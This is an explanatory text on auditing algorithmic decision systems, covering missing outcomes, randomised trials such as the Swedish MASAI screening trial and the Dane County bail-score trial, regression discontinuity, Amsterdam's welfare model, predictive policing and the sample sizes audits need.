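An auditor with no random sample and no lenient judges can still calculate the best and worst possible results. In New York, 74% of defendants were released and 15% of those failed to appear, which is about 11% of all defendants. The other 26% stayed in jail. If the judges had released everyone, the share failing to appear would have been between about 11%, if all the jailed defendants had appeared, and about 37%, if none had.

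A range that wide is of little use, but the range for a particular model can be much narrower. D’Amour (2025) explains why in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, using the example of a company that makes small loans. If the model would refuse a loan that an officer granted, the company can look up whether the borrower repaid. If both would refuse the loan, the missing outcome doesn't affect the comparison between them. The missing outcome matters only when the officer refused a loan that the model would have granted.

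In the method that D'Amour describes, developed by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst possible results is

(1 + *c*) × P(officer refuses and model would lend)

where *c* is the cost of refusing a good borrower, if lending to a bad one costs 1. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and these cases make up 4% of applications. The model's advantage over the officers is then uncertain by 0.06 per application. If the model is well ahead on the cases with known outcomes, this may be too little to change the verdict. A model that disagrees with the officers about a third of all applicants is a different matter. The range also narrows if the company has run two different lending policies side by side, because each reveals the outcomes of some people whom the other would have refused.

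Bail researchers can narrow their ranges by using the differences between judges if they know how often a lenient judge is tougher than a strict one on the same defendant. This is usually unknown because only one judge decides each case. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses evidence from a court where at least three judges rule on every case. When one of two judges was among the most lenient tenth and the other was not, they disagreed in one direction in 3.8% of cases and in the other direction in 0.6%. Applying a similar limit to New York's bail judges gives narrower ranges, but this assumes that judges in the two places disagree in similar ways.

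Liu and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to ask whether a better model exists. They first assume that the current model is right about every case with a missing outcome. No assumption is more favorable to the current model, so if another model still makes fewer mistakes in total, it must be better whatever the missing outcomes are.

For example, suppose a current model and a rival disagree about 1,000 claims, and officials have checked 800 of them. The rival was right about 600 of those and the current model about 200. Even if the current model is right about all 200 unchecked claims, its total is only 400, compared with the rival's 600. Liu and colleagues extend this to two groups of people and show how to find a rival that makes fewer mistakes for both groups without widening the gap in how often it flags each. An auditor could use that to challenge a model that treats one group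 harshly, without learning any of the missing outcomes.

The method is new, and Liu and colleagues are still preparing software and applications for it. It also requires at least a few observed outcomes of each kind for every type of person in the data. A benefits office that never opens claims below a certain score can't meet that requirement until it starts opening some of them.

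## Comparing outcomes with what would have happened without the system

Suppose a school uses software to predict which pupils will fail to graduate. An auditor can check whether the predictions are right and whether more pupils graduate because the school has the software. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Even perfectly accurate predictions won't help pupils if the school has no tutors. Crude predictions may still help a lot if the school acts on them.

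Hit rates and miss rates answer only the question about predictions. For the other one, write *Y*(1) for what happens to a pupil if the school uses the system and *Y*(0) for what happens if it doesn't, with 1 for failing and 0 for graduating. The effect of the system on that pupil is

*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

The effect of a tutoring system on a pupil is −1 if it saves the pupil from failing, 0 if it makes no difference and 1 if it causes the pupil to fail. Nobody can calculate this effect for any one pupil, because the school either used the system or didn't, and only one of the two outcomes can be observed. A benefits office can go back and investigate a claim that it skipped, but nobody can find out how a tutored pupil would have done without the system. An auditor can still estimate the average effect by comparing pupils who used the system with pupils who didn't. The reliability of her estimate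 depends on how good her reasons are for thinking that the two groups were otherwise alike.

An accurate risk score may even be a poor guide to whom to help. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, sort defendants awaiting trial by what they would do under two different decisions:

| If released without bail | If the judge demands cash bail | Name of the group |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | No new arrest | Safe |
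| New arrest | No new arrest | Preventable |
| No new arrest | New arrest | Backlash |
| New arrest | New arrest | Hopeless |

A risk score usually predicts only the outcome in the left-hand column, so it rates the "preventable" and the "hopeless" equally high, although bail makes a difference only to the preventable. Schools have the same problem. If a tutor would lower one pupil's risk of failing from 80% to 75% and another's from 40% to 15%, a school that ranks pupils by risk will send the tutor to the first pupil, who gains less.

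### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose the school's software gives each of 100 pupils a 60% risk of failing. The school tutors all of them, and 30 fail. The software may have forecast twice the true risk. Or 60 pupils would have failed without tutoring, in which case the forecast was accurate and the tutoring prevented 30 failures. The pupils' records would look the same in both cases, so an auditor who only compares the forecast with the results will conclude that the forecast was too high, even if it was accurate.

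The school could have tested both the forecast and the tutoring by picking 50 of the students at random and tutoring only those. About 30 failures among the other 50 would have meant that the forecast was right and tutoring halved the risk, while about 15 would have meant that the forecast was wrong and tutoring did nothing.

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. For instance, teachers may give up on a pupil whom the software has marked as likely to fail. If the pupil then fails as a result, the software looks more accurate because of the harm it caused. Weather forecasts don't have these problems because they don't affect the weather.

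Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. Perdomo and colleagues set out the theory in 2020, and Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, extend it to cases where some outcomes are missing. If θ stands for a model, *D*(θ) for the population as it becomes once the model is in use, and ℓ for the size of an error, the model's average error is

E over *D*(θ) of ℓ(*X*, *Y*, θ)

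where *X* is what the model knows about a person and *Y* is what happens to that person. The model appears twice, because it makes the forecasts and also alters the people they are about. Ordinary testing on old data leaves out the second of these.

Retraining can make a model more accurate while outcomes get worse. Suppose the school gives more tutoring to pupils with a higher forecast risk of failing, so that a forecast of *r*% leads to 60 − *r*/2% failing. In the first year the forecast is 60% and 30% fail. After the developers retrain the model on that result, it forecasts 30% for similar pupils the next year, so they get less tutoring and 45% fail. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the failure rate both settle at 40%. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would prefer this later model, even though more pupils fail than in the first year.

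Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles in this way if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecasts. If they respond more strongly, it may not settle. For example, if a school tutored only the students with a forecast above 50%, their forecast would keep swinging between 60% and 30%. Valdrighi and colleagues show that retraining only on cases with observed outcomes may produce a model arbitrarily far from the stable one.

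### Breast screening in Sweden

Random assignment is the most reliable way to get two similar groups. The best-known example for a public service using AI is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored every scan, then sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore compared two ways of organising the work, both using human readers.

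Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers allocated 105,934 women by lot and later excluded 19. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported what the screening found. The cancers that appeared afterwards are in the newest publication, from January 2026, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

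| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false alarms (772 against 765).

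The last row shows the trial's main measure, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. They are often aggressive, and a screening programme exists largely to prevent them. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The Lancet's press release, which ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), describes the gap as a 12% reduction.

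The researchers had set out to show only that AI does not raise the rate by more than 20%. They narrowly succeeded, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20. The firm result is that Swedish radiologists could cut their reading by almost half without a large increase in missed cancers.

Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). This comparison is less reliable than it looks. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. Some of these are probably cancers that AI helped to find years before they would have caused symptoms. Others may be growths that would never have done harm, and finding one of those raises the percentage caught as much as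 finding a deadly cancer does. The AI group had 68 *in situ* cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group.

Later screening rounds should help to tell these apart. If AI found dangerous cancers early, fewer will be left for the next round to find. Screening is ultimately meant to prevent deaths, and two years is too short to show whether it did. The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of scanner and fairly experienced radiologists. England began a larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

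### A risk score in the courtroom

Finding a tumour helps because doctors can treat it. A risk score for bail helps less directly, since the judge has to change the decision because of the score, and that decision then has to change what the defendant does.

Dane County, Wisconsin, made this comparison for the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to rate the risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials called commissioners saw the ratings, flag and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings and decided the other half without them. Researchers then followed the defendants for two years.

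*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people rated 5 for new crime, 45% were released without having to pay when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner didn't. The rate of new criminal activity was 28% with the score and 27% without, a difference well within the range of chance. The researchers also found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

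They offer two tentative explanations. The score may have sorted people poorly, since those with high ratings missed court only slightly more often than those with low ones. Bail may also deter hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would behave better if they had to pay bail. The score led to 13 more demands for bail per 100 people rated 5. If 5% of those 13 responded, the score would prevent less than one new crime per 100 defendants, so even a far more accurate score could not have achieved much through bail.

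The trial also makes it possible to compare judges' mistakes with and without the score. A judge makes a mistake if she demands bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, but nobody sees how that person would have behaved. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difference in mistakes between the two halves of the trial can still be calculated. Suppose each half has 1,000 hearings (the numbers are invented). Without the score, judges release 750 people, of whom 150 commit a crime and 600 behave. With the score, they also release 750, of whom 140 commit a crime and 610 behave.

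Because of the lottery, each half contains about the same number, *H*, of people who would behave if released. Judges without the score demanded bail needlessly from *H* − 600 people, and those with it from *H* − 610. Judges with the score therefore demanded needless bail from ten fewer people, whatever *H* is. They also made ten fewer mistaken releases. This reasoning requires that the score aff
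ects defendants only through the judge's decision, so the researchers didn't tell defendants whether the judge had seen it.

In the real data, from 1,891 first arrests in an early part of the trial, the score made no significant difference to either kind of mistake. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't. They demanded bail about equally often in both halves, 25.6% and 25.2%, so the score mostly changed who had to pay. Following the recommendations automatically would have led to more needless bail than leaving the decision to the judges. An earlier paper, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), found some signs that the score made judges more lenient with women and stricter with risky men, but little effect overall.

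The same score had a different effect on decisions in Utah, where judges were much harsher than its recommendations. Imai, Shin and colleagues have data on 9,855 first arrests there, from a trial that randomly selected the defendants whose scores the judge would see. Their published shares imply that judges released about 24% of defendants without bail when they saw the score and 18% when they didn't. About 17% of defendants whose scores were shown and 16% of the others were arrested again within two years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results would disappoint a county that bought the score to reduce crime, but could reasonably please one that wanted fewer people to face bail without a noticeable rise in crime.

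### Pupils on either side of a cut-off

Many agencies will never run a trial, but they can often get similar evidence by comparing people just above and just below a system's cutoff. If software labels every pupil with a risk above 50% as "high risk", a pupil at 51% gets the label and one at 49% doesn't, although the two hardly differ. If 83% of the pupils just above the cutoff graduate, compared with 80% of those just below, the label and whatever the school did because of it probably raised their graduation rate by about three percentage points.

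This method, called a *regression discontinuity*, needs only old scores and outcomes, so an auditor can use it years after the system went live. She has to check that nothing else changes at the same cut-off and that staff cannot alter a pupil's score to move it across. The result applies only to pupils near the cut-off, so it could miss a large benefit for the pupils at greatest risk.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Using nearly a decade of data, they found that the system accurately ranked pupils by risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation by a few per cent, but they couldn't rule out that it had no benefit. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe the effects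 as "weak or null".

Reporters at the technology news site The Markup found in 2023 that the system was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil wouldn't graduate on time. Some of those pupils could have graduated because the warning brought them help, like the 30 whom the tutors helped, but the effect near the cut-off is far too small for that to be the main reason. The figure is also consistent with the finding that the system ranks pupils well. If 25% of labelled pupils fail to graduate on time, compared with only 5% of the others, the label is informative even though it is wrong three times in four.

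Good predictions may have achieved so little partly because scoring pupils doesn't provide them with tutors. Perdomo and colleagues suggest it is also because at-risk pupils are concentrated in certain schools and districts. A state could reach these pupils about as efficiently by sending help to those schools, without scoring any individual.

Warnings can improve outcomes when somebody acts on them. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and the number of pupils who fail courses. Liu, Raji and colleagues report a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which students who got advice based on their data had a graduation rate seven percentage points higher than the rest. The trial combined the data with advisers, so an auditor can't tell from the result how much of the gain would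 have remained with a cheaper way of choosing students.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried its welfare model on live cases and compared the results with what its caseworkers had done before. A before-and-after comparison is weaker than one based on a lottery or a cut-off, because the applicants or the economy may change between the two periods.

The model, Smart Check, was meant to take over from the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. The city wrote down what would count as success more clearly than most public bodies do. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city's documents set out four aims: investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a higher share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than the caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's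 *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city also expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The city had also chosen a type of model whose reasoning people can follow. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Developers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which removed most of the model's gap between the nationality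 groups on the 2021 and 2022 applications.

The pilot ran in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, and it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem barely changed. The city dropped the model in November.

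On its own criteria the city was right to stop, but the result is less damning than it sounds. An office that flags more people usually has to reach further down the list, so its hit rate falls. A model that flags more people than the caseworkers did, with about the same hit rate, may actually be ranking them better. Lighthouse Reports thinks that the cut-off, a score of 0.56, was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real applicants. If 7% is also the share who deserve it, and nothing else differs, a score of 0.56 means odds of about

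(0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.096

or a chance of 9%. A higher cut-off might have met the aim of fewer investigations, though it would not have explained why the bias changed direction.

The city could no longer compare the model with its caseworkers on the same applications, because the model had fully replaced them. It could have randomly assigned half of the applications to the model and half to the caseworkers for the same three months. That would have shown whether the caseworkers' hit rate and biases had also changed since the earlier test.

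Simple before-and-after figures are even weaker evidence when other things change at the same time. New Jersey introduced a risk assessment for defendants in 2017 and then held far fewer people before trial, but the same reform also nearly abolished cash bail. Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that such successes are hard to separate from wider changes in how prosecutors work.

### Police patrols and recorded crime

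Software that predicts where crimes will happen is one of the hardest systems to judge, because the police who act on the predictions also produce much of the crime record. For example, two districts might each have 100 drug offences a year, with police noticing half of the offences where they patrol and a quarter elsewhere. If police patrol the first district to begin with, they record 50 offences there and 25 in the other. Software trained on these records will send them back to the first district, where they will again record twice as many offences. Each year's records appear to confirm the prediction, although both districts have the same number of offences.

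In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a published crime-prediction algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mostly to poorer and largely non-white neighbourhoods, even though estimates based on health surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city.

Patrols can also make a good prediction look bad. If an officer parks on a street where software predicts a burglary, the officer's presence may deter the burglar, and the prediction then counts as a miss. Extra recording raises the hit rate and deterrence lowers it, so an auditor can't measure either effect from the hit rate alone. Burglaries and car thefts are easier to study than drug offences because victims report many of them whether or not an officer is nearby.

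In 2023 The Markup published a test of crime-prediction software made by Geolitica, formerly PredPol, and used in Plainfield, New Jersey. Its reporters compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a hit rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and serious assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. The reporters used predictions for places that police did not then patrol, so deterrence by patrols there can't explain the misses.

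At that rate, an officer who followed the predictions would almost never have come across a predicted crime, but the software could still have been better than guessing. Each prediction covered a square of 500 by 500 feet, and Plainfield, at about six square miles, has roughly 670 such squares. Suppose the town has 300 robberies and serious assaults a year, and each prediction lasts for one of three daily shifts. A square and shift picked at random would then contain such a crime about 0.04% of the time, so a hit rate of 0.6% would be some 15 times better. That may still be no achievement, because crime clusters on a few streets and any experienced officer could also beat a random guess. The fair comparison is with a map of last year's crimes or with the officers' own choices.

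The hit rate also could not have shown whether the software reduced crime. In Plainfield, the software almost certainly did not, because the police department had hardly used it, according to a captain there who spoke to The Markup.

Trials of predictive policing have produced conflicting results. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) describes an experiment in Los Angeles in which officers were randomly assigned each day to use a map from either an algorithm or a crime analyst. The algorithm correctly predicted more of the crime than the analysts did, and patrols that followed it reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. Several of the researchers had a stake in PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software. In Shreveport, Louisiana, RAND researchers tested a different system by comparing police districts and found no significant reduction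 in property crime. That trial may have missed an effect because it included few districts and commanders did not always carry out the planned patrols.

### Objections to trials in public services

Patients can usually refuse to join a medical trial, but a person who needs welfare or faces a bail hearing has little choice. In Amsterdam, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates wrote in March 2022 that testing Smart Check on citizens affected their fundamental rights and that the city should stop. The council thought screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

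One reply is that a government which introduces a system for everybody at once doesn't ask for consent either, and learns less. This is convincing if the system will be introduced anyway, but it doesn't answer the council, which wanted no such system at all. A city can reduce the burden by first testing the model on old cases without consequences, as Amsterdam did. Such a test can measure only accuracy, though, because the predictions have no effect until somebody acts on them.

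Some officials also dislike withholding a useful tool from some people, but they rarely know beforehand that it is useful. In Dane County, the researchers detected no disadvantage to the people who went without the tool. An agency that can't introduce a system everywhere at once can choose by lottery which offices get it first. Nobody then waits longer than they would have anyway because of the budget.

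Delay is a more serious problem. Dane County started its trial in 2017, and the final report came out in January 2024. By then dozens of other American jurisdictions were using the same score. Agencies can shorten the wait by publishing early results with suitable warnings. Dane County's preliminary analysis in 2020 pointed to the same conclusion as the final report.

The two groups in a trial may also affect each other. Dane County's commissioners handled hearings both with and without the score, so they may have begun to apply its logic even when they couldn't see it. This would make the effect look smaller than it was, though it can't have hidden the effect entirely, since their decisions still differed between the two groups. In policing, the effect can look larger than it is. If patrols drive burglars into the next street, and that street is in the comparison group, the software seems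 to have prevented burglaries that only moved. Researchers can deal with both problems by assigning whole courts or police districts to one group or the other, but they then have far fewer units to compare, as in Shreveport.

Staff may also ignore the tool. Liu, Raji and colleagues mention a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers saw a computer's advice on which programme would best help each jobseeker, but largely disregarded it. Such a trial tests what the agency would be paying for, which is the advice as its staff actually use it, though developers can fairly object that it doesn't test the advice itself.

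An auditor can estimate both the effect of offering advice and the effect of following it. Suppose caseworkers follow the advice for 20% of jobseekers in one group, nobody in the other group gets it, and employment is one percentage point higher in the group with advice. Offering the advice then raised employment by one point. If the advice made no difference to jobseekers whose caseworkers ignored it, the whole gain came from the 20%, and their employment rate rose by 1/0.20, or five points. An agency with these results has a promising tool but a problem with how its staff use it, which it could address by asking caseworkers why they didn't follow the advice.

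## How many cases an audit needs and how long its finding holds

The number of cases an audit needs depends mainly on how common the outcome is and how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. The auditor can estimate this number before collecting data. An audit of a benefits model may need only a few hundred claims, whereas the Swedish screening trial followed more than 100,000 women and still could not establish that AI reduced the number of cancers appearing between screenings.

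### The margin of error

Suppose officials check a random sample of *n* flagged claims and a share *p* of them turn out to be false. The model's true hit rate then probably lies within

*p* ± 1.96 √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

"Probably" means that ranges calculated this way contain the true value about 95 times in 100. A hit rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points after 1,000 checks and 9 points after 100. In the invented benefits office, checks broke even at a hit rate of 38% if the ministry gave heavy weight to delays for honest claimants. After 1,000 checks, the auditor can say that the model's hit rate is below 38%. She can't say so after 100 checks, because the range then runs from 21% to 39%.

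To find the sample for a chosen margin *E*, she can turn the formula round:

*n* = 1.96² *p*(1 − *p*)/*E*²

An audit needs the most cases when the rate it measures is 50%. For that rate, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives 384 cases for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. A margin of 1 point takes 25 times as many, about 9,600. The size of the caseload hardly matters unless it is small. For a 5-point margin, an office with 500 claims could check 218 instead of 384.

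These formulas treat every case as separate evidence, which is often wrong. If one strict official decides 200 claims, her strictness affects all 200. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of cases per official and *r* measures how alike one official's cases are, from 0 to 1. With ten officials, 200 claims each and an *r* of just 0.05, the 2,000 claims carry about as much information as 180 independent ones.

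### Telling two rates apart

An auditor who compares a model with random selection, or a new model with an old one, has two uncertain rates. For rates *p₁* and *p₂*, she needs roughly this many cases in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true rates are the same. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, which means it will detect a real difference of this size four times in five.

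If 3% of all claims in an office are false and a model has a hit rate of 9%, an audit needs about 240 flagged claims and 240 random ones to show that the model beats chance. Distinguishing a hit rate of 9% from one of 8% takes about 12,200 claims in each group, because the difference is a sixth as large and the formula for sample size divides by its square. In the Swedish trial, the rates of cancer diagnosed between screenings were 0.155% and 0.176%. If those were the true rates, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

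Using the usual 5% significance level and 80% power implies that a false alarm is about four times as serious as a missed difference. An auditor looking for harm may prefer the opposite, since a false alarm requires only a second look, while a missed harm may continue for years. Raising the power to 90% increases the required sample by about a third.

When a small audit finds no significant difference, the two rates may be equal or the audit may have missed a real gap. Gan (2025) notes in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* that a significance test alone can't distinguish these cases, and recommends also reporting the range of plausible differences. A significant difference in a small audit can mislead too. With 240 claims per group and true hit rates of 8% and 9%, the result will be significant only if chance widens the observed gap to about five points, which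 would make the better model look far better than it is.

### Failures that should almost never happen

Some failures are so serious that an auditor wants to know whether they happen at all. Suppose she examines *n* cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so she can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

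After 300 clean cases, meaning cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1 in 100. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, an office needs about 30,000 clean cases, and somebody must have checked each one well enough to notice a failure. If one case fails, the office needs about 47,000 cases.

Driverless cars are the best-studied example. Public authorities license them, and the failure that matters most, a death, is very rare. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated by the rule of three that driverless cars would need to go 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. If the cars actually caused 20% fewer deaths, it would take about 11 billion miles to show with 80% power that they were safer. A hundred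 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out at three crashes compared with about 58. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, even with so few crashes. Waymo could get a clear result with far fewer miles than the RAND figures suggest because serious injuries are much more common than deaths and the improvement is much larger than 20%.

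Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so even with no deaths, that distance would be barely enough to apply the rule of three. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a local news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments over blame but makes one or two deaths hard to interpret.

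The 95% is the company's own analysis, though it publishes the data behind it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82% for its longer record. In Austin, where the sample was small, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for humans. The institute could calculate these rates only because Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage. Other companies must report their crashes but not their miles, so nobody can calculate their rates.

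Both comparisons use the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or tired. A city choosing between driverless and ordinary taxis would learn more from a comparison with sober professional drivers. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways. Skye Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Lower speeds may account for some of the difference in injuries.

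Most public bodies will never have this many cases. A ministry that uses AI to help decide on five large dams or bridges a year, for example, could go ten years without a failure and still have a true failure rate of 6%. To tell a success rate of 80% from one of 70%, it would need about 290 projects decided with the system and 290 without, which would take 116 years. The ministry therefore has to rely mostly on evidence from before the decisions, such as tests on past projects and expert review of the system's advice.

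That kind of evidence counts for driverless cars too. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher objects that the RAND calculation treats a car as if nobody knew anything about it but its mileage. Engineers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the researcher would ask how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. An auditor can accept this and still want to know how strong the earlier evidence was, particularly if it came from the manufacturer.

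### Small groups and many comparisons

An audit with enough cases overall may have very few from the people who most need its protection. In the invented benefits office, the model flags 7.4% of honest claims. Suppose 40 honest claims come from one small immigrant community and the model flags six of them, or 15%, about twice the general rate. The 95% range runs from about 6% to 30%, so the true rate for this community could be about the same as the general rate or four times as high.

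A larger comparison group hardly helps when the group being audited is small. Waymo explains this with a class of 20 pupils, half of whom fail an exam that 30% of the district's pupils fail. The difference isn't statistically significant, and comparing the class with 100,000 other pupils instead of 1,000 would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from the class having only 20 pupils. The British benefit model's figure for claimants over 65 has the same weakness, since they made only 0.1% of the requests.

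To get more cases from a small group, an office can check extra ones, or several offices can combine their records. Combining several years of records also adds cases, but the model may have changed during that time. If there are only six wrong flags, it may be more useful to read those six files and see whether they have something in common.

Checking many groups creates the opposite problem. If a model treats 20 groups exactly alike and the auditor tests each one separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is

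1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

if the tests are independent. Combinations multiply quickly. Two sexes, six age bands and ten nationalities make 120 groups, of which about six will look unfairly treated by luck alone. A vendor accused of bias can then say, sometimes correctly, that the auditor went looking until she found something.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 20 groups, this means accepting only results that luck would produce at most once in 400 tries. The correction nearly doubles the number of cases the auditor needs in each group, and the small groups already have too few. She could instead name in advance two or three groups she has reason to worry about, and treat a surprising result for any other group as a lead to test on next year's claims.

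### Stopping early

If an auditor checks the results every month and stops as soon as they are significant, she is running many tests. With ten checks, her chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to check the results after every case without raising that chance.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether 9% of the claims a model flags are false, or 3%, the rate random selection would achieve. She starts with a score of 1. Each time a flagged claim turns out to be false, she multiplies the score by 3 (0.09/0.03), because that result is three times as likely if the rate is 9%. Each time the claim turns out to be honest, she multiplies the score by 0.94 (0.91/0.97). She concludes that the rate is 9% if the score reaches 16 (0.80/0.05), and 3% if it falls to 0.21 (0.20/0.95). With these limits, the chance of concluding 9% when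 the rate is 3% is about 5%, and the chance of the opposite error is about 20%.

She would stop the test and find in the model's favour if three of the first ten claims were false, and against it if she saw 25 honest claims in a row. She would need very roughly 50 claims on average, compared with about 75 if she fixed the number in advance.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) applies this approach to fairness. The regulator sets a tolerance, such as a maximum gap between two groups' approval rates. The auditor sends the system one case at a time. After each answer, she compares how well the results so far fit the best explanation within the tolerance with how well they fit the best one outside it. She stops when one fits much better than the other, or when her budget runs out.

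In the experiments, the audit often reached no verdict within a realistic budget when a model's gap was close to the tolerance. It also needed many more cases when it compared only people who deserved a positive decision, because there are fewer of them. Access to the model's scores as well as its decisions sometimes shortened the audit, but a gap between average scores is not the same as a gap between approval rates. The method's stopping limits are practical settings and lack the proven error rates of Wald's simpler test.

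### Letting the owner do most of the work

Checking thousands of cases is expensive, and the company that benefits from a good result could reasonably pay for it, if the auditor could trust what it reported. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how she can verify the company's work with much less effort than doing it herself. The simplest version goes like this, with invented numbers:

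1. A company fixes its model and claims that the model's replies settle 70% of the letters citizens send to an office.
2. The auditor collects about 8,000 new letters at random and gives them to the company.
3. The company runs the model on all of them, marks each reply as a success or a failure, and hands over the full list of marks.
4. The auditor confirms that about 70% of the marks are successes, then picks 300 letters at random and marks those replies herself.

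To raise its result by one percentage point, the company would have to give false marks to at least 80 of the 8,000 replies. The auditor's 300 would then have a 95% chance of including at least one of these, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. If all 300 marks agree with hers, false marks have probably added less than a point to the result, and sampling error adds about another point of uncertainty in either direction.

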